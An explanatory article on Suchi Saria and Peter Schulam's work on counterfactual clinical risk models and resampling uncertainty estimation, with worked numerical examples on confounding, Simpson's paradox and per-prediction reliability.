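# Suchi Saria and Peter Schulam on counterfactual models and the reliability of individual predictions

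## Two ways a prediction can mislead a decision-maker

A clinical risk model is a formula that turns facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and test results, into the probability of an outcome, such as death or kidney failure. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a program adjusts the formula until its predictions match the known outcomes of thousands of past cases as closely as possible. They then test the formula on cases they held back, and call the model accurate if its average error is low. Hospitals want such models because they could help with decisions such as who needs a bed and who can go home.

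Suchi Saria and Peter Schulam worked together at Johns Hopkins University on when a prediction of this kind can safely guide a decision. Saria directs an AI and health lab there and founded Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company, according to the National Academy of Medicine's profile *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*. She advised Schulam's doctoral dissertation. Two of their papers deal with models that pass the accuracy test but still mislead. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) concerns predictions that depend on how doctors happened to treat the patients in the training data. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (2019) concerns individual patients for whom a generally accurate model is badly wrong.

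### Asthma and pneumonia

The 2017 paper opens with a case from the mid-1990s, when a project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that high-risk patients could be hospitalized and low-risk patients could recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods, each fitted to data from 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to these records and described their background in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died.

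Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Another program was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without.

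Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd, but it was true of the records. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that had kept their death rate low.

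None of this reached patients. The team reasoned that if the rule-learning program had learned the pattern, the neural networks had too, and nobody could inspect a network for similar patterns. For example, pregnant women might also appear safe because they received extra care. The team instead used logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand. Their caution looks justified, because when Caruana's group later fitted a readable model to the same data, it also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. The group suspected that extra care was again the cause.

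How much of the effect came from intensive care is less certain than many retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors called this explanation probable and also suggested that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Schulam and Saria instead describe a definite policy of direct admission. The exact split matters little to their argument, because either way the low death rate depended on care that patients sent home would not receive.

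### What the model predicts and what the doctor needs to know

Caruana and colleagues proposed fixing such a model by making it readable and letting experts delete or redraw the suspicious parts. Schulam and Saria agree that the patterns are dangerous but see a more basic fault in what supervised learning is set up to predict. Their argument uses four terms.

An *action policy* is the rule or habit, written or not, that people followed in choosing the actions recorded in the data, such as "asthmatics go to intensive care." *Observational data* are records of ordinary practice, where nobody assigned the actions at random. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) note in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, which Schulam co-wrote, that almost all hospital data are observational. Whoever fits a model to hospital data typically doesn't know the policy behind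 them.

A *potential outcome*, written Y[a], is the outcome a person would have if action a were taken, whether or not it was. An asthmatic with pneumonia has one potential outcome under intensive care and another under no treatment, written Y[∅]. Only one of the two can appear in the records. A *counterfactual prediction* is a prediction of the potential outcome under a stated action. An example is this patient's risk of death if untreated.

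A supervised model instead estimates how often patients like this one died, given whatever treatment they tended to get. That can be the right number to use. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the model to count asthma as lowering mortality, because the insurer expects asthmatics to keep receiving the same care. But a doctor deciding whether to give that care cannot assume that it will be given.

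### An invented example

The arithmetic is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that without treatment 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die, and 10% of other patients. Treatment cuts anyone's risk by three quarters, to 5% and 2.5%. Doctors treat 90% of the asthmatics and 10% of the others, and within each group they pick patients at random. The death rate in the records is then a weighted average, the share treated times the treated risk plus the share untreated times the untreated risk:

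- asthmatics: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- others: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.25%

A supervised model given only the asthma history will predict these two figures, and more data will only make its estimates more precise. The figures rank patients with and without asthma in the opposite order from their untreated risks, even though asthma doubles the risk among both treated and untreated patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Ghassemi and colleagues use the asthma case to illustrate it.

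Now let the habit change, so that doctors treat only 10% of asthmatics:

| Group | Share treated | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics, old policy | 90% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Asthmatics, new policy | 10% | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Other patients | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 9.25% |

The asthmatics' recorded risk has nearly tripled, from 65 deaths per thousand to 185, though no patient's biology has changed. The old model could cause this increase if the hospital sent asthmatics home because the model predicted a 6.5% risk.

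Schulam (2019), in his dissertation *Probabilistic Models for Exploring, Predicting, and Influencing Health Trajectories*, separates two easily confused errors. The first occurs when practice changes. A model fitted under the old policy predicts a 6.5% risk of death for a group that now dies at a rate of 18.5%. This can happen when a model moves to another hospital or when the same hospital changes its practices over the years. The second error can occur without any change in practice. The model correctly predicts a 6.5% risk of death under the old policy, but a doctor who reads this as the patient's risk if sent home is wrong, because that risk is 20%.

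Fitting the model only to untreated patients would solve the problem in the invented hospital, because doctors there choose whom to treat at random within each group. Real doctors, however, tend to withhold treatment from patients who look well, so the untreated asthmatics in real records would die less often than asthmatics in general would without treatment. How ill a patient looks is a *confounder*, something that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Schulam and Saria reject fitting only to untreated patients for this reason. They propose the counterfactual Gaussian process, which models the effect of treatment explicitly and relies on assumptions about confounders that no dataset can confirm.

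Slides for a talk on Saria and Schulam's *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* illustrate the same problem as the asthma case with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A rise in temperature and a rise in white blood cells both signal sepsis. If doctors at one hospital treat every high temperature aggressively, a model fitted there will associate fever with low risk. At a hospital where doctors go by the white cell count instead, the model will underestimate the risk to feverish patients who are seriously ill. The slides also cover a business predicting which customers will cancel their accounts, where past discounts and emails correspond to treatment.

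Checking a model's accuracy after deployment does not reliably expose the fault either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical clinic that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the therapy, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. These patients die sooner than before, and the model now separates short from long survivors even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. A high AUC after deployment therefore does not establish that patients are better off.

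Medical researchers now often call the alternative "prediction under intervention". The practice has not become standard, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) still lists its absence as a limitation of clinical prediction models.

### A good average and a bad single prediction

Even if a model answers the right question and treatment habits don't change, it can still be wrong about an individual patient, because its accuracy is an average over many people. In another invented example, a model predicts the risk of death for 1,000 patients. It is off by 2 percentage points for 990 of them and by 60 for the other 10. The average error is 2.58 points, which looks excellent, but the doctor can't tell from it which patients have the 60-point errors.

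*Pointwise reliability* is how far one particular prediction can be trusted, as distinct from average accuracy. It tends to be poor where there is little training data. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) note in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* that a model can perform very poorly on a group with few members in the dataset while its overall accuracy stays high. Developers can measure performance on each group if they know which groups to check, but a patient with an unusual combination of ordinary features may not belong to any group they thought of.

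The average itself may also stop being valid. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Saria and Subbaswamy cite a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that did well on data from the hospital where it was trained but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Testing on held-back cases from the original hospital could not have revealed this drop, because those cases shared the hospital's peculiarities. A change of action policy is one form of dataset shift, so this problem overlaps with the asthma problem.

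Many methods for estimating the uncertainty of each prediction must be built in during training, so a hospital that buys a finished model cannot add them. Schulam and Saria therefore looked for a check that works on a trained model without changing it. Their algorithm, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates how much a given prediction would change if the training sample had been different. If it would change a lot, the software can withhold the prediction and leave the case to the doctor.

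### Prevention, identification and maintenance

The tutorial combines both lines of work in one programme. Saria and Subbaswamy, then her colleague at Johns Hopkins, observe that engineers who build bridges or run nuclear plants have a discipline for reasoning about failure, called reliability engineering, and that machine learning has no equivalent. They take three principles from reliability engineering: prevent failures or make them less likely, identify failures and monitor reliability once the system is running, and fix failures when they occur.

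The 2017 paper belongs to prevention. Much earlier work on dataset shift was reactive, adapting the model to samples from the place where it would run. Developers usually cannot get data from every place where a model might run, and may not know during training which places those will be, so Saria and Subbaswamy want them to work out in advance which shifts are likely and build a model that is protected against them. Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment protects against one such shift, a change in who gets treated. The 2019 paper belongs to identification because its method scores each new prediction after deployment, when developers can no longer prevent the error.

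Reliability checks and counterfactual models address different problems, so neither can replace the other. The tutorial describes two checks for a single prediction, whether the training data contain similar cases and whether the model was accurate on them. In the invented hospital, the 6.5% prediction for asthmatics would pass both, because the records include plenty of asthmatics and 6.5% of them did die. The prediction is reliable in the pointwise sense, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home. A counterfactual model may have the right target but almost no data relevant to a patient unlike anyone in its records.

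According to the tutorial, maintenance was still largely an open problem in 2019. The natural fix for an ageing model is to retrain it on recent data, but once doctors act on the model's predictions, those predictions affect the data. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he goes without ECMO and dies, as do others like him. Developers then retrain the model on these deaths, and the prediction for the next such patient falls to 0%.

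## Theory of the 2017 paper: learning what would happen under a chosen treatment

Schulam and Saria's counterfactual Gaussian process (CGP) models how a measurement, such as a blood test result, would change over time under a chosen sequence of treatments. It can learn this from ordinary hospital records only under certain assumptions, which are easiest to understand for a single treatment decision.

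### One decision

Let X stand for what the records contain about a patient, A for the treatment the patient received and Y for the outcome. The records can supply P(Y | A = a, X), the distribution of outcomes among patients with features X who received treatment a. A doctor considering treatment a needs P(Y[a] | X), the distribution of outcomes if all patients with those features received it. The two are equal under two assumptions:

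- *Consistency*: a patient who received treatment a had the outcome Y[a]. This can fail if one label in the records, such as "intensive care", covers very different treatments.
- *No unmeasured confounders*: among patients with the same X, the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. In other words, X includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

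The proof takes one line:

P(Y[a] | X) = P(Y[a] | A = a, X) = P(Y | A = a, X)

The first equality holds because, without unmeasured confounders, knowing that a patient received treatment a gives no further information about Y[a]. The second follows from consistency.

The result is useful only if some patients with features X received treatment a. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) lists this condition, called positivity or overlap, with the other two. If one kind of patient always gets the same treatment, any prediction for that kind of patient under another treatment is pure extrapolation. Schulam and Saria do not state an overlap assumption, though their method needs one in practice.

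### Severity that nobody wrote down

In the previous section's invented hospital, 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if untreated, and treatment cuts anyone's risk by three quarters. Now suppose that half of the asthmatics have severe pneumonia, with an untreated risk of 30%, and half have mild pneumonia, with an untreated risk of 10%, so the average is still 20%. Doctors can see who is severely ill, and they treat all the severe patients and none of the mild ones, but they don't record the severity.

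In the records, 10% of untreated asthmatics and 7.5% of treated asthmatics die. A model given only the asthma history and the treatment will therefore estimate the untreated risk of death as 10%, half the true figure. Treatment will seem to prevent one death in four, when it prevents three in four. Consistency holds here, but an unmeasured confounder biases the estimate, and more records would not remove that bias.

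Recording severity would remove the confounder but expose a lack of overlap. Doctors treated every severe patient, so the data could not show the 30% risk for severe patients without treatment. If doctors had left even one severe patient in ten untreated, a model given the severity could learn both risks and recover the 20% average.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives a real case, a model fitted to data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It predicts that one example patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. The medication is unlikely to cause the higher risk. Past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk.

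Adding every available variable can also mislead, because the treatment or habit being studied may cause some of them. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a model of covid-19 deaths among 17 million UK adults in which smokers appeared to be at lower risk. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and including it probably hid part of the harm. Policy-makers at first concluded that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

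### Why not divide the stay into hours?

During a hospital stay, doctors repeatedly choose treatments in response to measurements, the treatments change later measurements, and both happen at irregular times. The CGP is designed to estimate P({Y_s[**a**] : s > t} | H_t). Here H_t is the history of all measurements and treatments up to time t, **a** is a planned list of later treatments with their times, and Y_s[**a**] is the value the measurement would have at a later time s under that plan.

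It would be simpler to divide the stay into hours, average the measurements within each hour and treat each hour as one decision, but this can create a confounder. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 8:10, a doctor gives fluid at 8:15, and the pressure is high again by 8:50. Another patient has steady pressure with the same hourly average and gets no fluid. The two look equally ill in the averaged data, so if the first patient later does worse, the model will attribute the worse outcome to the fluid.

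Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, tested this on simulated data. The simulated measurement moved like a weight on a spring, and treatment became more likely when recent readings were low. They kept about one reading in five, then fitted a continuous-time model and models that used averages over windows of 1, 10, 20 and 25 time steps. When treatment depended strongly on the readings, the models with 20-step and 25-step windows estimated the opposite of the treatment's real effect. The continuous-time model's estimates were unbiased. The simulation isolates the problem, but it was far easier than learning from real data because every model had the correct value of all parameters except the treatment effect.

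Very short windows also cause problems because they produce long sequences, and the variance of one common estimator can grow exponentially with sequence length, as Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020) point out in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*. Continuous-time models such as the CGP don't require choosing a window, but they generally need stronger assumptions about how all the measurements behave together.

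### A model of the whole chart

The CGP treats a patient's chart as a *marked point process*, a probability model of when events happen and what is recorded at each. Every chart entry has a time t and may contain a measurement y, a treatment a, or both; z indicates which. The model multiplies three factors, each of which depends on the patient's history up to t:

λ(t) p(z | t) × p(y | t, z) × p(a | y, t, z)

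- The *event model*, λ(t) p(z | t), gives the rate at which entries occur and the chance that each is a measurement, a treatment or both.
- The *outcome model*, p(y | t, z), gives the probability of the measured value.
- The *action model*, p(a | y, t, z), gives the probability of each treatment once the doctor has seen that value.

The outcome model is a Gaussian process, a probability model over whole curves. It has a mean curve, which earlier treatments shift, and a rule for how strongly the values at any two times are related. From a few measurements, it can predict the rest of the curve and the uncertainty at each point.

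Fitting the model means finding the parameters θ that make the recorded charts most probable. For one patient, Schulam and Saria maximize what they call the adjusted likelihood:

ℓ(θ) = Σ log p(y | t, z) + Σ log [λ(t) p(a, z | t, y)] − ∫ λ(s) ds

The sums run over the chart entries and the integral over the whole period of observation. The first sum measures how well the Gaussian process fits the measurements. The second measures how well the model predicts when entries occurred and which treatments doctors chose. The integral is the expected number of entries, and subtracting it penalizes the model for predicting entries that did not occur. With a constant rate λ, for example, 12 entries in 24 hours contribute 12 log λ − 24λ, which is largest when λ is one entry every two hours.

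### From the chart to the potential outcome

A model can fit the patient charts perfectly and still be wrong about untried treatments, as the hidden-severity example shows. Schulam and Saria keep the consistency assumption and add two others.

*Continuous-time no unmeasured confounders* is the assumption that, given the recorded history, neither the timing of entries nor the choice of treatment depends on the patient's future potential outcomes. It would fail if a nurse noticed that a patient looked grey and called the doctor early without recording what they saw.

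Measurement times are *non-informative* if, given the history, the values staff record have the same distribution as the values they would find if they always measured at that time. Staff may still measure some patients more often than others. Soleimani, Subbaswamy and Saria (2017), in *Treatment-Response Models for Counterfactual Reasoning with Continuous-time, Continuous-valued Interventions*, note that doctors time kidney tests based on whether past results suggest decline. This is harmless if those results are in the history. But if staff order a test because of something they never recorded, the measured values will be worse than the patient's typical values.

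The proof in the paper's supplement then repeats the one-decision argument for each future measurement:

1. Write the joint probability of the future values as a product in time order, with each value conditional on the earlier ones.
2. In each factor, add the planned treatments that precede the value, as if they were already on the chart. With no unmeasured confounders, this leaves the probability unchanged.
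3. By consistency, replace each potential outcome with the actual value under those treatments.
4. Because measurement times are non-informative, treat the earlier values as chart measurements. Each factor is now the probability of a measurement given an ordinary patient history, which is what the outcome model predicts.

One of the anonymous reviewers of Schulam and Saria's paper had asked for a diagram of causes and effects to clarify the assumption about confounders, and the published supplement contains one. The diagram allows one hidden cause, such as a staff shortage, to affect all the timings and treatments, and another, such as frailty, to affect all the measurements. No hidden cause may affect both. In the supplement, the diagram replaces the assumption about confounders and consistency follows from the framework, but the assumption about measurement times remains.

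### Where the adjustment comes from

Schulam and Saria describe the second sum in the likelihood as an adjustment for the way treatments depend on the patient's condition. But neither this sum nor the integral affects the best fit of the outcome model if the event and action models don't share parameters with it, because the likelihood then splits into two parts that can be maximized independently. Schulam and Saria assumed separate parameters in their study of dialysis patients and left the event and action models unspecified. This also answers a reviewer who asked what form λ takes and how to compute its integral, since fitting the outcome model under this assumption doesn't require specifying λ or computing the integral.

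The protection against old treatment habits comes instead from conditioning on the treatments. For a single choice made just after time t, the ordinary baseline model predicts

P(Y | H_t) = Σ P(Y | a, H_t) P(a | H_t)

where the sum runs over the possible treatments and the last factor is the old action policy. The CGP estimates P(Y | a, H_t) for each treatment and never takes the average. In the original version of the invented hospital, where doctors treated 90% of asthmatics at random, the baseline would learn the recorded 6.5%, a blend of the treated and untreated risks. The CGP would learn 5% and 20% separately, and would go on giving the same two answers if the hospital changed its habits.

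Another of Schulam and Saria's reviewers asked how much the counterfactual argument is needed to arrive at the final model. With separate parameters, the software fits a regression of each measurement on earlier measurements and treatments, which a statistician could write down without mentioning potential outcomes. But the argument is needed to decide what the regression must include and when its output describes a patient whose treatment departs from past practice. In the hidden-severity example, the same regression runs without an error message but gives 10% instead of 20%.

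The action model is needed again to predict outcomes under a rule rather than a fixed plan. A rule such as "give dialysis whenever the blood test exceeds this level" doesn't set treatment times in advance, because they depend on how the patient responds. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, describes how to simulate such a rule by replacing the old treatment process with the new one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It also warns that evaluating a new rule on past records can fail catastrophically when the rule leads to treatments outside those records.

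### What the records cannot settle

Schulam and Saria concede that no statistical test can confirm their assumptions, as the invented hospital illustrates. In its records, half of the asthmatics were treated, of whom 7.5% died, and half were untreated, of whom 10% died. Another hospital could produce the same records if all its asthmatics were equally ill, doctors treated half of them at random and the treatment was weak. The model's answer of 10% would be right only in the second hospital.

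Schulam and Saria therefore call for sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. Suppose the treated half would have died at an unknown rate r without treatment. The average untreated risk is (10% + r)/2, which is 10% if r is 10%, 20% if r is 30%, and 30% if r is 50%. If the hospital sends home anyone below 15%, the decision changes when r reaches 20%, and doctors can judge whether the treated patients were that ill. The 2017 paper includes no such analysis for the CGP.

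### Repairing the model by hand

Caruana's group would have experts correct a readable model by hand. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. Caruana and colleagues found that readability did not reduce the model's accuracy on the pneumonia data, where its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to inspect.

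Inspection has the strong practical advantage of working on data that don't record treatment. The 46 features in the pneumonia data cover history, examination, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not treatment, so nobody could have fitted a CGP to them. Inspection also reveals faults unrelated to treatment. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the dataset used zero for a rate that was normal or not measured.

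Caruana (2022) advises developers to leave suspect features in during training and edit them afterwards. If they removed asthma at the start, the model could learn part of asthma's effect through a related feature such as wheezing. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for such editing. One physician used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 patients to predict which children need treatment for sepsis. Predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because of how doctors treat fever, and the physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk to sick children.

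An expert who inspects a graph can see that it is wrong without knowing the right value. In the original invented hospital, deleting the asthma term would raise the asthmatics' predicted risk from 6.5% to at most 9.25%, the other patients' risk. That is still less than half of the 20% risk asthmatics would face without treatment. An expert is also unlikely to notice a distortion that looks plausible. If treatment makes a very dangerous condition appear only moderately dangerous, the graph still slopes the right way. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their models are based on correlation and that causal analysis would be "tremendously useful". Schulam and Saria regard interpretability as complementary to their method. Inspection is the better safeguard when the records omit treatment, but it cannot estimate patients' untreated risk.

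### The case for ordinary risk models

In *Precision psychiatry*, the clinical researchers Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) respond to an article that concluded that ordinary, non-causal prediction models may be futile and even harmful. They call this conclusion "overstated and misleading". They argue that a high risk under current care identifies someone who needs more help, and that trials can show which help works on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness, so that clinicians can offer some of them closer follow-up or treatment for substance misuse. They accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods.

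Van Geloven and colleagues reply in effect that more intensive treatment departs from current care, so a prediction under current care cannot show how much a patient would gain from it. In the invented hospital, treatment lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points for an untreated asthmatic and by 7.5 for an untreated patient without asthma. But the ordinary model ranks the patients without asthma as higher risk, so a hospital that used it to assign a few extra places would give them to the group that benefits less. The defence is stronger when the help is new and is added to care that everyone will continue to receive.

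Low predictions are more dangerous, because they can lead doctors to withhold care. QRISK3, which British GPs use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started statins later. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

Regular updating keeps an ordinary model in line with current practice, but it can undo the model's benefits. Suppose a hospital leaves asthmatics untreated, and its model correctly predicts a 20% risk of death. The hospital starts treating everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and the asthmatics' death rate falls to 5%. Developers update the model to predict 5%, so the hospital stops treating them, and their death rate returns to 20%. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar problem with a hypothetical warning system for septic shock,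 which seems to overestimate risk because staff act on its warnings.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result in their simplified setting. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. If a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then either treatment did not change or it changed only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A model can therefore stay calibrated without helping any patients, or become less accurate because doctors used it to save lives.

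Work on prediction under intervention has moved to much larger datasets. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* applied the idea to preventive treatment for 4 million people in the UK. The first version that handled several interventions was less well calibrated than earlier models, and a second version, with two components, fixed this. Both versions rely on the assumption that the researchers already know which factors cause which, and even 4 million records cannot verify that. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (2026) considers cases where treatment has changed too much to validate an old model directly. Researchers can still estimate risk under a hypothetical treatment, but only with further untestable assumptions, so the paper recommends the method as a complement to other checks.

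A randomized trial of the model itself would avoid the dispute over confounders. Researchers would give the model to some hospitals or care teams and not others, then compare how their patients fared. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the gold standard but caution that they can take several years, and the model may be out of date by then.

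## Theory of the 2019 paper: scoring how far to trust one prediction

Resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE) treats the training set as one of many samples that developers could have collected. It estimates how much the model's prediction for today's patient would change if different patients had come to the hospital when developers collected the data.

### From refitting to a single step

The usual way to estimate this variation is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the old one. If the old sample has 1,000 patients, the developers draw one at random 1,000 times, putting each patient back after the draw, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. They refit the model to this new sample, record its prediction for today's patient, and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the recorded predictions estimates how much the prediction would vary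 between real samples.

Every bootstrap round needs a full refit. If training takes an hour, 1,000 rounds take six weeks, and a hospital that bought a finished model usually can't retrain it at all. Instead of refitting the model, Schulam and Saria use the fact that a bootstrap sample differs from the original data only in how often each case counts. Let w be the list of these counts, and w₀ the list for the original data, in which every case counts once. They estimate how the fitted parameters θ would change if the counts went from w₀ to w.

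Their estimate needs two quantities from the trained model. The gradient of a case is the slope of its training error as the parameters change, and the matrix L holds one such gradient per case. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the total training error. Changing the weights changes the total gradient by L(w − w₀). Moving the parameters from θ to θ* changes it by about H(θ* − θ). A refit should end with the same total gradient as the original training, so the two changes must cancel:

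θ* = θ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀)

Statisticians call this first-order step the infinitesimal jackknife. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018), Giordano, Stephenson and Liu found that it can be ten times faster than refitting and proved bounds on its error for finite samples.

### The algorithm

RUE takes L, H, the number of simulated refits b and a damping term λ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add λ to each diagonal entry of H and call the result H̃.
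2. Compute A = H̃⁻¹L once.
3. Draw weights w by sampling the n training cases n times with replacement.
4. Set θ* = θ − A(w − w₀) and predict every test case with these parameters.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are b predictions for each test case.
6. Return the variance of each test case's predictions. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the uncertainty score.

Damping is needed because training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so the error may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. If the curvature in one direction is 0.01, a gradient change of 4 would move the parameters by 400. With λ = 0.99, it moves them by 4. Schulam and Saria choose λ so that the curvature in the flattest direction is at least 1. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since measuring the inputs in different units changes the curvature but not the threshold.

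### A worked example

Take the model y = θx and three training cases. The best fit by least squares is θ = 2. With half the squared error as the training error, the gradient of each case is −x times its error:

| x | y | Prediction | Error (y − 2x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 3 |

The Hessian is the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Suppose a bootstrap sample contains the first case twice, the second once and the third not at all. The weights change by (1, 0, −1), so the total gradient changes by −1 − 3 = −4, and RUE estimates θ* = 2 + 4/14 ≈ 2.29.

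An exact refit gives 2.67. The estimate falls short because RUE divides by the original curvature of 14, while the new sample's curvature is only 2 × 1 + 4 = 6. Dividing 4 by 6 gives the exact increase of 0.67. In a sample of thousands, omitted and repeated cases largely offset each other, so the curvature changes much less. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derive further terms that account for this change. The next term brings the estimate here to 2.45. Their error bounds require the training error to curve upwards in every direction near the solution, which is often not the case for neural networks.

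The variance of θ* over all possible draws is 1/14, so the variance of the prediction at x is x²/14. The standard deviation is 0.53 at x = 2 and 1.60 at x = 6, which is well outside the data. Three cases give 27 equally likely draws, and refitting exactly on each gives a standard deviation of 0.72 at x = 2. RUE's figure of 0.53 is about a quarter lower than this bootstrap figure in this tiny sample.

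### Similar cases and their errors

The main theoretical result in Schulam and Saria's paper, Claim 1, explains what makes a score high or low. Let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction itself, which measures how strongly the prediction at x responds to each parameter. Let r_i be the model's error on training case i. The proof has four steps:

1. For small parameter changes, the prediction at x changes by g(x)ᵀ(θ* − θ), so its variance is g(x)ᵀV[θ*]g(x).
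2. From the algorithm's update, V[θ*] = H̃⁻¹L V[w] LᵀH̃⁻¹.
3. Each weight has variance (n − 1)/n, and each pair of weights has covariance −1/n. (The paper prints the first fraction upside down.) With many cases, V[w] is close to the identity matrix and drops out.
4. By the chain rule, the gradient of case i's training error is r_i g(x_i).

Putting these together gives

σ²(x) ≈ Σ r_i² k(x, x_i), where k(x, x_i) = [g(x)ᵀH̃⁻¹g(x_i)]²

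The squared score is thus a sum of squared training errors, each weighted by the similarity k between the training case and the new one. In the worked example, k is (x × x_i/14)², and the sum is x²(1 + 4 + 9)/196 = x²/14, as before. The claim also covers yes-or-no outcomes such as death. For these, f(x) is the log odds of the outcome, and r_i is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome.

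Step 3 needs care if training included a penalty on large parameters or stopped early. In those cases, *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same linear step with continuous random weights, subtracts the average gradient. RUE's algorithm does this automatically because its weight changes always sum to zero, but the simplified formula does not.

Schulam and Saria use the formula to argue that RUE applies the two checks in Saria and Subbaswamy's tutorial. The *local fit criterion*, accuracy on similar training cases, follows from the factor r_i². The *density criterion*, the number of similar training cases, follows from H, because more similar cases add curvature to H, which reduces k. With a hundred equally informative cases instead of one, the sum has a hundred terms, each a ten-thousandth as large, so the variance falls to a hundredth.

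Similarity here depends on the model, because two patients are similar if their predictions respond to the parameters in the same way, even if their recorded features differ. In Schulam and Saria's simulation of a curve that rises and levels off, some training cases far apart on the x-axis had similar gradients, so a check based on distance between raw inputs would have missed the similarity.

### Laplace and sandwich estimates

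An older method, the Laplace approximation, estimates parameter uncertainty from curvature alone. It uses H⁻¹ as the parameters' covariance, so the variance of a prediction is about g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x). In the worked example this is also x²/14. If the outcomes were 4, 6 and 4 instead, every error would double but θ would stay at 2. RUE's standard deviation at x = 2 would double from 0.53 to 1.07, while the Laplace standard deviation would stay at 0.53 because the curvature depends only on the x values.

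This comparison is a little unfair to Laplace, since its users can estimate the noise level from the errors and rescale the result. But a single noise level cannot capture errors that are larger for some patients than for others. Suppose a model has one parameter per hospital ward and predicts a test result as the ward's average. With λ = 1 and an assumed noise level of 1, the two methods give these standard deviations:

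| Ward | Training patients | Size of each error | RUE | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard to predict | 100 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Small | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| New | 0 | none | 0 | 1.00 |

Both methods flag the small ward, but only RUE separates the hard-to-predict ward from the ordinary one. Damping causes a serious weakness in RUE, which shows up in the new ward.

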